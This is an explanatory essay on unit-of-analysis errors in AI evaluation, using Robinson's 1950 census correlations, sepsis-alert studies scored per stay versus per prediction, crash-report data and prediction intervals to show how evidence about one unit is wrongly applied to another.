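# Unit-of-Analysis Mismatches in AI Risk Arguments

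## Units of analysis and the errors that come from changing them

A unit-of-analysis mismatch occurs when evidence describes one kind of thing and the conclusion describes another. This matters for arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because developers usually test AI in one form and people use it in another. For example, vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that read like true ones) because the tools were built to look up documents before answering. The vendors were using evidence about the tools' design to draw a conclusion about their answers. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, compares that advertising with a later preregistered test by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

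The 17% figure is also limited because it describes queries, while a law firm mostly worries about errors that reach a client after a lawyer has checked the work. Reynolds separates four things that people conflate in such arguments: answers on a test (all that a test score records), outputs of a product, work after human review, and the consequences of using that work.

### The terms

The unit of analysis of a statement is the kind of thing the statement is about, such as a query, a person, a hospital or an industry. In an argument from evidence, the unit of the evidence is the kind of thing measured, and the unit of the claim is the kind of thing the conclusion is about. When the two differ, the argument needs a bridging assumption, which is whatever must be true for a finding about one unit to hold for the other. An example is "Our hospital is like the hospitals in the study." Changing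 the unit is an error only when the bridging assumption is missing or false.

AI has its own units of analysis, and in everyday speech "the AI" can mean any of them. A model is the trained network without the software and rules around it. A system, or product, is a model plus its tools, permissions, data access, safeguards and interface. A deployment is one system in use by particular users in one place over a period. The operator is the organization that runs the deployment, and is often not the company that trained the model.

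A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a benchmark evaluation as an assessment of model outputs against such a set, typically automated and with no human subjects. It adds that a high score does not imply better performance by the model's users on real tasks. In industry, "evals" most often means benchmark evaluations, so "the model passed its evals" usually refers to outputs on a test set.

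*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical deployments of one model, both advising on patients. In deployment A, the software passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first reply. In deployment B, the software makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The deployments behave differently even though the model is the same. In general, B = f(M, S, C), where B is deployed behaviour, M is the model, S is everything built around it, and C is the context: the users, the task and the oversight. A test of M shows what B will be only if S and C stay constant or make no difference.

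### Robinson's census result

Social scientists ran into this problem long before AI, with people and places as the units. In the first half of the twentieth century they often wanted to know how two traits go together in individuals but had figures only for areas. So they correlated the areas and drew conclusions about the people. The sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), tested that habit against the 1930 US census, where he could compute the correlation both ways. ("Ecological" here means only that the data describe groups, usually the residents of an area.)

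One of his pairs was foreign birth and illiteracy, among people aged ten and over. Of 13.2 million foreign-born people, 9.9% were illiterate, against 3.1% of 84.1 million native-born people. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was +0.118. Robinson then took each state's percentage of foreign-born residents and its percentage of illiterate residents and correlated those. The result was −0.526. Across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions it was −0.619. (With native birth in place of foreign birth, all three signs flip.)

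Someone with only the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants read better than natives. The state pattern arose because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the natives were more literate. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that the state correlation should be −0.46, but the reversal remains with the corrected figure.

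Robinson also correlated race with illiteracy. The correlation was positive at all three levels, but it rose from 0.203 across individuals to 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the larger divisions, even though all three calculations covered the same people.

In an invented example of the reversal, three hospitals each handle 1,000 cases and use an AI diagnostic tool on some of them.

| Hospital | Cases with the tool | Errors with the tool | Cases without it | Errors without it | All errors |
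|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 30 (15%) | 800 | 80 (10%) | 110 (11.0%) |
| B | 300 | 36 (12%) | 700 | 49 (7%) | 85 (8.5%) |
| C | 400 | 36 (9%) | 600 | 24 (4%) | 60 (6.0%) |
| Together | 900 | 102 (11.3%) | 2,100 | 153 (7.3%) | 255 (8.5%) |

Hospitals that use the tool more have lower error rates, and the three points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is −1. Across individual cases, the correlation between tool use and error is about +0.07, and within every hospital the error rate is five percentage points higher with the tool than without it. Hospital C has the lowest error rate both with and without the tool, and it also uses the tool most. A vendor who had only the hospital totals could truthfully report that the hospitals using the tool most have the lowest error rates. A buyer who concluded that a case is safer with the tool would commit the ecological fallacy, which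 means inferring facts about members from group data without a sound bridging assumption. The case-level figures do not prove that the tool causes errors either, since doctors may turn to it for the hard cases.

Robinson explained that this can happen because the correlation across hospitals depends only on the totals, while the correlation across cases depends on the cells inside the table, and many different sets of cells fit the same totals. For example, Hospital A had 200 cases with the tool and 110 errors. Given only those totals, all 110 errors could have occurred in cases with the tool, or none of them could have.

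He also gave the exact relation between the two correlations. Write T for the correlation across all individuals, W for the average correlation inside the areas, and E for the correlation across areas. Let a and b, each between 0 and 1, measure how strongly each of the two traits clusters by area. Then:

E = [T − W × √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)] / (a × b)

Robinson was right to conclude that area correlations cannot substitute for individual ones, but his reason was too strong. For a positive relation, E can equal T only if W is at least as large as T. He thought this practically never happens, because people within one area are more alike than people across a country. But in his own birthplace figures E is negative and T is positive, which by his formula requires W to be larger than T. W is also larger in the hospital table, at about 0.08 compared with about 0.07 for T. His conclusion still holds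 because E equals T only if W has exactly the right value, and someone who has only area data cannot check whether it does.

Grouping can also produce a strong correlation when there is almost none across individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a 2025 paper on cause and effect in epidemiology, includes an invented data set in which two variables correlate at 0.998 across group averages and at −0.07 across individuals.

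### The opposite error

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh pointed out that Robinson had shown something narrower than the lesson many researchers took from him, that only data on individuals are worth having. Firebaugh was quoted in Harvard Medical School's account of *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009), a later study of the same census. *Revisiting Robinson* used a multilevel model, which estimated together the effects of a person's own traits and of the person's state on the odds of being illiterate. The personal trait was whether someone was native white, foreign-born white or Black, and the state-level trait was whether the state had Jim Crow laws, which segregated its schools by race.

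Illiteracy varied a great deal between states, and the mix of people living in them did not account for the differences. Including the states in the model considerably weakened the links between illiteracy and a person's race or birthplace. Segregation laws had a strong effect, raising illiteracy among both white and Black residents, but more among Black residents. So part of Robinson's individual correlation reflected differences between states and their schools rather than between people.

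Suppose an analyst had predicted each state's illiteracy rate from its mix of residents, using the national rate for each group. The predictions would have been least accurate in the states where the laws had the most effect. This is the individualistic (or atomistic) fallacy: inferring facts about groups from data on their members while ignoring what differs between the groups. Firebaugh gives another example from the 1968 US presidential election. George Wallace, a segregationist, did better in regions with a higher percentage of Black residents, although Black voters were less likely than others to vote for him. Other voters must therefore have been more likely to choose him in those regions. Individual voting data pooled across the country would not have shown this, and regional totals alone would have suggested that Black voters supported him.

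Some important factors exist only at the group level. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, mention whether a person lives in a democracy, and the risk of catching a sexually transmitted infection, which depends on how common the infection is as well as on the person's own behaviour. A hospital's rule that a second doctor must check every AI recommendation is also a group-level factor. Even a flawless study of how well individual doctors spot AI mistakes could be a poor guide to how many mistakes get through in a hospital with that rule.

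### Wholes and parts

A hospital's cases are members of a group, whereas the filter and the model inside a chatbot are parts of a whole. Assuming that a whole has a property merely because its parts do is the fallacy of composition, and assuming that the parts have a property merely because the whole does is the fallacy of division.

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has a property because its parts have it. One spectator who stands at a cricket match sees better, but nobody sees better if everyone stands. In AI, a program that can read a company's private email and another that can post to the public web may each be harmless alone, but they can leak the email if they are connected.

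The fallacy of division is inferring that something true of a whole is also true of its parts. For example, a chatbot may never give out instructions for making a weapon because a separate filter screens every answer. Inferring that the model inside the chatbot would refuse on its own would then be a mistake, since anyone who ran the model without the filter would get the instructions.

Some properties of the parts carry over to the whole. If every brick in a wall is red, the wall is red, but a wall of light bricks can weigh several tons. Both inferences have the same form, so telling which one holds requires knowing how the property behaves. The same is true of inferences between groups and their members.

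### When a change of unit is sound

Reynolds gives a checklist for connecting one finding to the next. The two should match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, and wherever they differ, the argument needs separate evidence to connect them. Describing both in the same words is not enough. A benchmark and a law firm's work may both consist of "legal tasks", but the benchmark may supply the relevant text with each question, while the firm's lawyers have to find it.

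**The members are alike in the relevant respect.** Every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that training sets), so a fact that depends on the weights alone, such as the model's size, holds in every deployment. How often the model gives dangerous medical advice depends on much more than the weights. Similarity in one respect is also weak evidence of similarity in another. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three leading models under four set-ups, with 180 transcripts in all. Instructions that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. An operator who assumed that a safeguard proven on one model would work on the next would have been wrong here, although all three were general-purpose models of the same class.

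**The quantity adds up across members.** Robinson's national count of illiterate Black residents, 1,512,000, is the sum of nine divisional counts: 4,000 in New England, 32,000 in the Middle Atlantic states, and so on. Injuries, costs and electricity use add up in the same way. Rates do not add, but averaging them gives the correct overall rate if each is weighted by the number of cases behind it. Correlations can be neither added nor averaged in this way. Even for counts, a national total does not determine the figure for any one site. Counts of past events can be added, but forecasts sometimes cannot. If companies each expect to win customers by adopting AI before their rivals, adding up their expected gains does not give the gain to the whole industry, because the rivals would lose those customers.

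**A tested mechanism links the levels.** Loney and Nagelkerke's example is air pollution. The level of fine particles in a city is a cause of what each resident breathes, it changes from day to day, and largely the same people live there throughout. A rise in hospital admissions after bad days therefore does tell researchers something about individuals. The conditions are strict:

- The group-level factor has to change what individuals are exposed to.
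- It must affect the outcome only by that route.
- It must not share an unmeasured cause with the outcome.
- A rise for the group must not mean a fall for some members, as would happen if people stayed indoors on bad days and ended up breathing cleaner air.

When these conditions hold, group data can be better than individual data. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets are probably more careful than those who don't, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the helmet with the effect of being careful. A law requiring everyone to wear a helmet avoids this problem, at least in principle. In Australia, surveys before and after such a law found that the number of children cycling fell by more than the number wearing helmets rose, by a factor of 15 in one comparison and 2.2 in another. Although the mechanism had looked reasonable, these counts showed that the law was changing injuries by keeping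 children off bicycles, which breaks the condition about a single route.

An AI company creates a similar opportunity when it switches on a new safeguard for all its customers on the same day. A drop in incidents across all customers would be some evidence about what the safeguard does in a single deployment, provided that nothing else changed that week and few operators relaxed their own checks in response.

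### Totals and single sites

Whether an average is the right figure depends on who is asking. Suppose 100 hospits each use the same AI system on 10,000 cases a year. The system contributes to one injury a year at each of 95 hospitals and to 21 at each of the other five. The total is 95 + 105 = 200 injuries a year, an average of two per hospital.

A regulator who wants to know how many people the system injures nationwide can multiply the average of two by 100, however the injuries are distributed across hospitals. But no hospital in the example has two injuries, so the average would mislead the director of any one of them. It is double the true figure at 95 hospitals and far below it at the other five. A director needs to know which group the hospital resembles or, without that information, needs a range that would cover a single hospital (a prediction interval) instead of the average.

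The regulator's average also has to account for hospital size. If the five bad hospitals were ten times the size of the others, with ten times the injuries, the total would be 1,145 injuries. A regulator who averaged the hospitals' rates without regard to size would still expect two injuries per 10,000 cases, when the true figure was about eight. A regulator with a duty to each group of patients, and not only to the national count, also needs to know the rate within each group. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls it "distributional concealment" when average scores mask failures among minority populations, among novice users or in unfamiliar settings.

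### Faults that resemble a change of unit

Other errors can arise between a measurement and a conclusion, and they need different fixes. Sampling error, for example, comes from measuring too few of the right unit, so more data reduces it. A hospital that checks 50 of its own cases and finds two errors has the right unit but an imprecise estimate, and checking another 500 would help. More data does not correct a change of unit. Robinson used a census of 97 million people, so he had almost no sampling error, yet the sign of the correlation still reversed when the unit changed. Similarly, adding half a million benchmark questions would give a very precise estimate, but only of performance on benchmark questions.

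An invalid measure gives wrong results for the thing it measures. If a grader rewards confident wording, the scores are wrong even for the answers it graded, and, as Reynolds notes, such a result has failed before anyone tries to extend it. Fixing the problem requires a better scoring rule.

Conditions can also change over time while the unit stays the same. A hospital's figures from January may be wrong for June because its patients are different or its staff have stopped double-checking. The remedy is to measure again. The distinction between a change in conditions and a change of unit is less clear if the vendor replaces the model in March. The product keeps its name, but by the definitions above the hospital is now running a different system, so the January figures are out of date and also describe the old system rather than the new one.

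## Finding the unit of the evidence and the unit of the claim

Reports of AI test results often don't state their units, so the reader has to work them out. The reader can identify most of them by taking the following steps in order.

1. Write the conclusion as one sentence with a subject. "The tool is accurate" is too vague to check. "An alert from this tool on our wards is right at least one time in five" has a subject (an alert on our wards), and a measurement could contradict it. If a report only hints at its conclusion, write the sentence that the decision at hand depends on.
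2. Find what the researchers counted and what they divided by. The methods section usually has the answer even when the abstract doesn't. For a percentage, ask "percent of what?" For an average, ask what each averaged item was.
3. Name both units. The subject of the conclusion gives the unit of the claim, and the denominator usually gives the unit of the evidence.
4. If the units differ, write the bridging assumption as a sentence that could be false. "The results should generalize" is no use here, because almost no observation would contradict it.
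5. Ask what evidence supports that sentence. A measurement in the unit of the claim is best. If there is no evidence at all, cut the conclusion back to the unit of the evidence.

### One sepsis alert, scored two ways

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model version 2, a widely used program built into hospitals' electronic records, is designed to predict sepsis. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches the threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment.

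Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the program on 31,951 hospitalizations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them (3.3%). Clinicians never saw the program's scores. The researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and evaluated the predictions in two ways, by hospitalization and by individual prediction.

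| | Per hospitalization | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A whole hospital stay | Each hourly check during a stay |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of positives that were correct | 14.5% | About 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | About 6 | About 24 |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Its unit is the case, which can be a whole hospital stay or one hour of it.

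Suppose a hospital committee reads the left-hand column and concludes, "At Tufts, an alert would have been right about one time in seven." That claim is about alerts, but the evidence counts hospital stays. The paper's figures imply that the program flagged about 650 stays with sepsis and 3,830 without, and dividing the second number by the first gives the 6. The "6 false alerts" are therefore six stays that crossed the threshold at least once. The paper's label for this method, "patient-level", is also slightly off, because the 31,951 stays belonged to 25,760 patients and anyone who came in twice is counted twice.

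The committee's bridging assumption is that alerts divide into true and false in the same proportion as the stays they occur in. That could easily be false, since one patient can set off many alerts. The evidence in the right-hand column contradicts it. When the researchers checked the scores hour by hour, sepsis followed within eight hours only about 4% of the time that the score was over the threshold.

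The 24 comes from the percentage of correct alerts, which Tuttle and colleagues calculated at each hour of the stay and then averaged, giving more weight to hours with more patients. Weighting each hour by its number of alerts would have given the overall percentage. Their supplement gives counts that show the difference, at eight points in the stay, for a version of the analysis in which each alert silences later ones for eight hours. Those counts total 209 true alerts and 3,680 false ones, or about 18 false alerts per true one. Averaging the eight percentages, weighted by number of patients, gives 4.1%, or about 24. These ratios are roughly three and four times the 6 that the committee started with.

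### Why the figures differ

A patient might score above 25 at six hourly checks on Monday and at three more on Wednesday afternoon, shortly before sepsis begins. An evaluation per hospitalization counts this patient as one success with no errors, while an evaluation per prediction counts three true alerts and six false ones.

The per-hospitalization method produces that result because, for a stay with sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excludes Monday's alerts. Researchers can identify those eight hours afterwards, but a nurse on Monday can't know that sepsis is two days away.

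For a stay without sepsis, the method uses the highest score from the whole stay. The program's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flags) therefore describes an eight-hour window, while its specificity (the share of other cases it doesn't flag) describes an entire stay. Each figure makes sense separately, but the AUC combines them, and Tuttle and colleagues object that the result "does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision problem".

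Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Their short stays gave the program few chances to raise a false alarm, which made it look better at telling the two groups apart.

Scoring per hospitalization does not always make a model look better. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied another sepsis model to 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin and found similar AUCs whether it used each patient's peak score or every hourly score. On American test data, the peak-score method gave the lower AUC. The longer a patient without sepsis stays, the more chances they have to get a high score by luck. When the researchers matched patients with and without sepsis for length of observation, the peak-score AUC in Berlin rose by 0.08.

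Other hospitals can't use the size of the gap at Tufts to correct their own figures. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the Epic program trained on local patients at Mass General Brigham, another Boston-area system. The program's AUC was 0.89 per hospital visit and 0.84 per prediction, also looking eight hours ahead.

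### Which figure answers a clinician's question

A nurse who has just received an alert wants to know how likely this patient is to develop sepsis in the next few hours. The per-prediction percentage gives that likelihood, provided the study measured outcomes over the number of hours the nurse cares about. The per-hospitalization percentage addresses a different question, which the Berlin study phrases as "Did this patient ever cross the alert threshold?" This percentage is useful to a manager who puts each flagged patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay and needs to know how long the list will be. The AUC measures how well the program ranks cases, but clinicians see alerts rather than rankings, so it is not a direct answer to either question.

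The time window needs the same attention as the unit. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a study of four health systems, found that 2–4% of predictions over the threshold were correct when sepsis had to begin within four hours, and 13–26% were correct when it could begin at any time during the stay.

Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that the results of scoring per prediction depend on how far back and how far ahead the analyst chooses to look, which makes them harder to interpret clinically. They recommend reporting these results alongside those from the older method more routinely. They tested the general version of the program in only one health system, and expect that tuning it to local patients would improve it.

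The study's most alarming result is that the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when repeat alerts were silenced. The test is relevant because many hospitals silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, and early false alarms can hide later warnings that would have been correct. But in the supplement's example of a missed case, the patient's score crossed the threshold ten hours before sepsis began, and the silencing rule suppressed a later high score. The study counts that later hour as a miss even though staff would already have had one alert. The 0.53 describes hours of monitoring, and reading it as proof that the program warns staff about patients no better than chance would change the unit again, from hours to patients.

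### Two tools for reporting the units

Two proposals from 2026 would make evaluators write down most of the information a reader would otherwise have to find using the five steps. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), who work at Microsoft, propose a record for AI products that can take actions, such as a customer-support agent that issues refunds. Each record ties one version of a product and one claim about it to one decision, such as whether to release it.

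The evaluator first records the decision and the exact wording of the claim it requires. Other fields cover the product's tools, permissions and safeguards, the unit of analysis, the numerator and denominator, and how the evaluator checked what happened. The last field helps prevent a common change of unit, in which an evaluator counts an agent's message that it has issued a refund as a refund. Only the account ledger shows whether the money moved. If the evidence comes from a different configuration, the evaluator must list what changed and argue that the result still applies. A reviewer then states the narrowest claim that the evidence supports.

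In the record for Tufts, one might write that the general version of the program, at a threshold of 25, flagged about six stays without sepsis for every stay with it. One would add that this ratio does not establish how many of the alerts reaching a nurse would be true.

However, the record puts the unit of analysis and the wording of the claim in different sections and has no field for comparing them. The field on transferring evidence covers changes to the product, but at Tufts the unit changed from a stay to an alert while the product remained the same. An evaluator could fill in every box correctly and still miss this change. Adding a line for the unit of the claim next to the unit of analysis would help.

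The other tool is the "evaluation contract", a set of conditions to meet before using data from deployed AI systems to compare them. It comes from *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's case study is self-driving cars, where most public data come from reports that regulators require. One example is California's count of disengagements, the occasions during testing when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. The contract covers five kinds of mismatch, only some of which are changes of unit.

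| Mismatch | Example from self-driving cars | Is it a change of unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Treating few disengagements as proof of safety | No. The measure may be invalid even for the fleet it came from. |
| Exposure | Using a company's crash count to judge its risk per mile | Yes, from a fleet's total to a mile of driving. |
| Domain | Using results from one city to describe driving elsewhere | Yes, if the claim is about the system everywhere. If it is about one other city, the unit is the same and the conditions differ. |
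| Capture | Comparing a company whose cars report crashes automatically with one that waits to hear from owners | No. One company's records are less complete. |
| Governance | Letting the company under evaluation choose the comparison | No. The problem is a conflict of interest. |

Dividing by miles fixes a missing denominator, but it does nothing about crashes that a company never heard of.

The crash reports required by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), have several of these faults. The notes to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explain that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the counts aren't adjusted for either. Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million. The first has four times as many crashes but less than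 half the rate per mile. NHTSA also warns that companies with better data links may report more crashes simply because they learn of more. One crash can also generate several reports, so the number of rows in the file is the number of reports, not crashes. Analysts can use the file's incident numbers to match reports of the same crash.

Often only the operator has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate. The robotaxi company Waymo could compare its crashes with those of human drivers over 7.14 million miles because it had its own mileage records, but it also had a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping operators involved and requiring them to disclose their definitions and methods, with independent replication where possible.

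The record is more useful for finding a change of unit, because its users have to state the unit, the numerator and the denominator. The contract is better suited to comparing rival systems, where differences in what each company records can matter as much as differences between the systems, but it is only a set of principles, with no form to fill in. Neither paper tests its proposal on real decisions, and Palia and colleagues warn that theirs could turn into box-ticking if organizations reward people for completing it.

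### Wording that hides a change of unit

Some phrases make step 1 harder because they leave the subject vague.

"AI fails at clinical diagnosis" could mean all AI, most of it, or the one system somebody tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI, gives a hypothetical example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model, with a plain question and no tools or web search. They write in their abstract that "LLMs" (large language models) fail at clinical diagnosis, and a news story then says that "AI" does. The subject of the claim has widened twice with no new evidence. Reassuring claims can widen in the same way, as when one chatbot's good results become "AI is safe for patients". Writers can avoid this by naming the version tested and its settings, and by using a bare plural such as "LLMs" only when they have evidence from a range of systems.

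**"The model" is sometimes used to mean a product.** Epic's program has "model" in its name, but the alerts a nurse receives also depend on the hospital's threshold and its rule for silencing them. When Tuttle and colleagues changed only the silencing rule, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Palia and colleagues make the general point that a product may inherit a model's weakness without inheriting its measured failure rate. Even a harm rate measured on the model alone can change while the model stays the same, because it also depends on how testers tried to elicit harm, scored the answers and chose their samples (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*).

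A success rate is ambiguous unless it comes with a denominator. "The attack works 1% of the time" might describe single prompts or whole campaigns in which an attacker keeps trying. If each prompt has an independent 1% chance of success, a campaign of 200 prompts succeeds about 87% of the time. A vendor could advertise the 1% and a critic could publish the 87%, and both would be right. Writing "1% of prompts" or "87% of 200-prompt campaigns" would make clear which risk was measured.

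## From an average score to one deployment

A hospital deciding whether to install an AI tool usually has evidence about other hospitals and needs a conclusion about itself. If nothing sets it apart from the hospitals in the study, their average result is a sensible first guess for its own. How far off that guess might be depends on how much the hospitals differ from one another, which a confidence interval for the average does not show.

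A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the average. It narrows as researchers add hospitals, because they can estimate the average more precisely. A prediction interval is a range for the result at one new hospital, so it stays wide if results differ substantially between hospitals, however many researchers add.

Suppose an AI agent completes 80 of 100 varied tasks. It may have completed nearly every task of one kind and almost none of another. The 80% is a fair forecast for the next task only if someone picks that task the same way as the first 100.

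### One program at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital stays, including emergency visits, at four US health systems. For each system, they found the alert threshold that would flag 60% of the stays with sepsis (60% sensitivity).

| Health system | Stays | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
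| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The last column counts hospital stays. Counting each score over the threshold instead, and treating it as correct if sepsis occurs at any later time in the stay, lowers Emory's figure from 25% to 14%.

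Chance does not explain the differences in AUC. The 95% confidence interval was 0.81 to 0.83 at Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth, and no two of the four intervals overlap.

The thresholds vary even more. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis stays at Emory but would have caught fewer at Michigan, where reaching 60% required lowering it to 14. The four thresholds average about 29, which was right only for Oregon.

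All four systems had tuned the program on their own past patients, so the results do not show how an untuned copy would perform. The results also leave out some of the hardest cases. The program gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that period. These patients accounted for 10% of sepsis stays at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

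The AUCs may also be too high, because the program was sending live alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders. Silent testing would have avoided this, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. But Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large distortion less likely.

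### The range for a fifth system

If a fifth system comes from the same population as these four, it is equally likely to take any of the five places in a ranking by AUC. It therefore has a two-in-five chance of coming first or last, outside the observed range of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own validation at three sites had produced AUCs from 0.83 to 0.86, and three of the four systems in the table fell outside that range.

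Calculating a 95% range also requires assuming that the systems' results follow a bell curve on a suitable scale. The calculation has four steps.

1. Convert each AUC, p, to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). An AUC cannot exceed 1, but a logit has no upper limit, so the final range will stay within bounds. (Without this step, the upper end would be an impossible 1.04.) The four logits are 1.516, 1.735, 2.197 and 2.442.
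2. Find their mean, m = 1.973, and their standard deviation, s = 0.423. The mean corresponds to an AUC of 0.88. Each system gets equal weight because the question is about a system, not a patient.
3. Add up the two sources of error in predicting the fifth system. It will differ from the true average, with variance s². The estimate of that average is also off, with variance s²/4. The two errors are independent, so the total variance is s² × (1 + 1/4).
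4. Multiply the square root of that total by t = 3.182, the value for a 95% range with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of systems). This is larger than the familiar 1.96 because four values give only a rough estimate of the spread.

With k systems, the two intervals are:

Confidence interval = m ± t × s / √k

Prediction interval = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here the confidence interval is 1.973 ± 0.673 and the prediction interval is 1.973 ± 1.504. The table shows both converted back to AUCs, along with a third range estimated from the four published confidence intervals. This third range accounts only for chance differences in which patients each system was tested on.

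| Question | 95% range for the AUC |
|---|---|
| What was the average at these four systems? | About 0.87 to 0.88 |
| What is the average across all systems like them? | About 0.79 to 0.93 |
| What will a fifth such system get? | About 0.62 to 0.97 |

A vendor could truthfully quote the first range, but it would be nearly useless to a fifth hospital. A larger study would help only up to a point. If a study of 100 systems found the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.87 to 0.89, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.76 to 0.94.

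### How little four sites can support

With four systems, the estimate of the spread is very uncertain. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from a little over half to almost four times the estimated 0.423. Four values are also too few to check the bell-curve assumption.

Another formula, common in meta-analysis (the pooling of results from many studies), uses k − 2 degrees of freedom. That raises t to 4.303 and widens the range for a fifth system to about 0.48 to 0.98, which includes performance no better than guessing.

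These four systems are also not a random sample. All of them had staff who could tune and evaluate the program, and many hospitals lack such staff. Emory's result combines six hospitals, so individual hospitals may differ from one another more than the four systems do.

The program may still perform more consistently than the interval suggests. The Tufts and Mass General Brigham evaluations described earlier found per-stay AUCs of 0.86 and 0.89, both close to the average of the four. The comparison is loose, since Tufts used the untuned version and the studies scored stays differently. But much of the interval's width, from 0.62 to 0.97, probably comes from the small number of systems rather than from known failures.

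A prediction interval can stay wide even when there are many studies. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies of different sepsis models. The average AUC was 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. With 34 studies, the choice between the two formulas for degrees of freedom makes almost no difference, so the width of the prediction interval reflects real variation in the results.

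That interval is for a comparable model in a new setting, which is a broader case than a fifth Epic customer. The 34 studies differed in their models, patients, definitions of sepsis and time windows, and several used the same public datasets. When Lee and colleagues kept one study per overlapping dataset, 22 remained and the prediction interval was almost the same, at 0.683 to 0.985. The average may be too high, because where a study reported several models, the reviewers could choose the best-performing clinically relevant one.

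### From a group to one person

Even a hospital that has tested a tool on its own patients knows only the tool's average score across them, but a doctor has to treat one patient. Psychologists have studied the step from group average to individual by measuring the same people many times. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, reanalysed six such datasets. In one, 78 people rated their worry, depressed mood and other feelings four times a day for 30 days.

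The researchers calculated the correlation between worry and depressed mood in two ways. Across the 78 people on a single occasion, it averaged 0.71. Within one person over time, it averaged 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89, so the group figure was a poor guide to individuals.

Group and individual averages were statistically equivalent for 14 of 15 variables, but the average correlations agreed in only four of nine comparisons.

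The paper's best-known result is that variation was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. This figure, a ratio of standard deviations of correlations, overstates the contrast. Each group correlation covers the same 78 people on a different occasion, so the group correlations can vary little. Comparing their spread with the spread between people is much like comparing a confidence interval with a prediction interval.

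The spread between people is the more useful finding. For worry and depressed mood, the standard deviation between people was 0.22. If each person had given about 130 independent answers, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Successive answers from one person are not independent, but when Fisher and colleagues removed that dependence, the standard deviation fell only to 0.21.

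The bridging assumption here is called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if everyone follows the same pattern and that pattern is stable over time, so a snapshot of many people matches a long record of any one of them. Typing is not ergodic. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice, but any given typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, if heavy chatbot users in a survey are lonelier than light users, we can't tell from that whether a particular user feels lonelier on days of heavier use.

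A finding can also be true on average without being true of most people. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives the example of cortisol, a stress hormone. People with mood disorders have higher levels on average, but a study that followed 30 individuals found large differences between them in how cortisol changed with mood.

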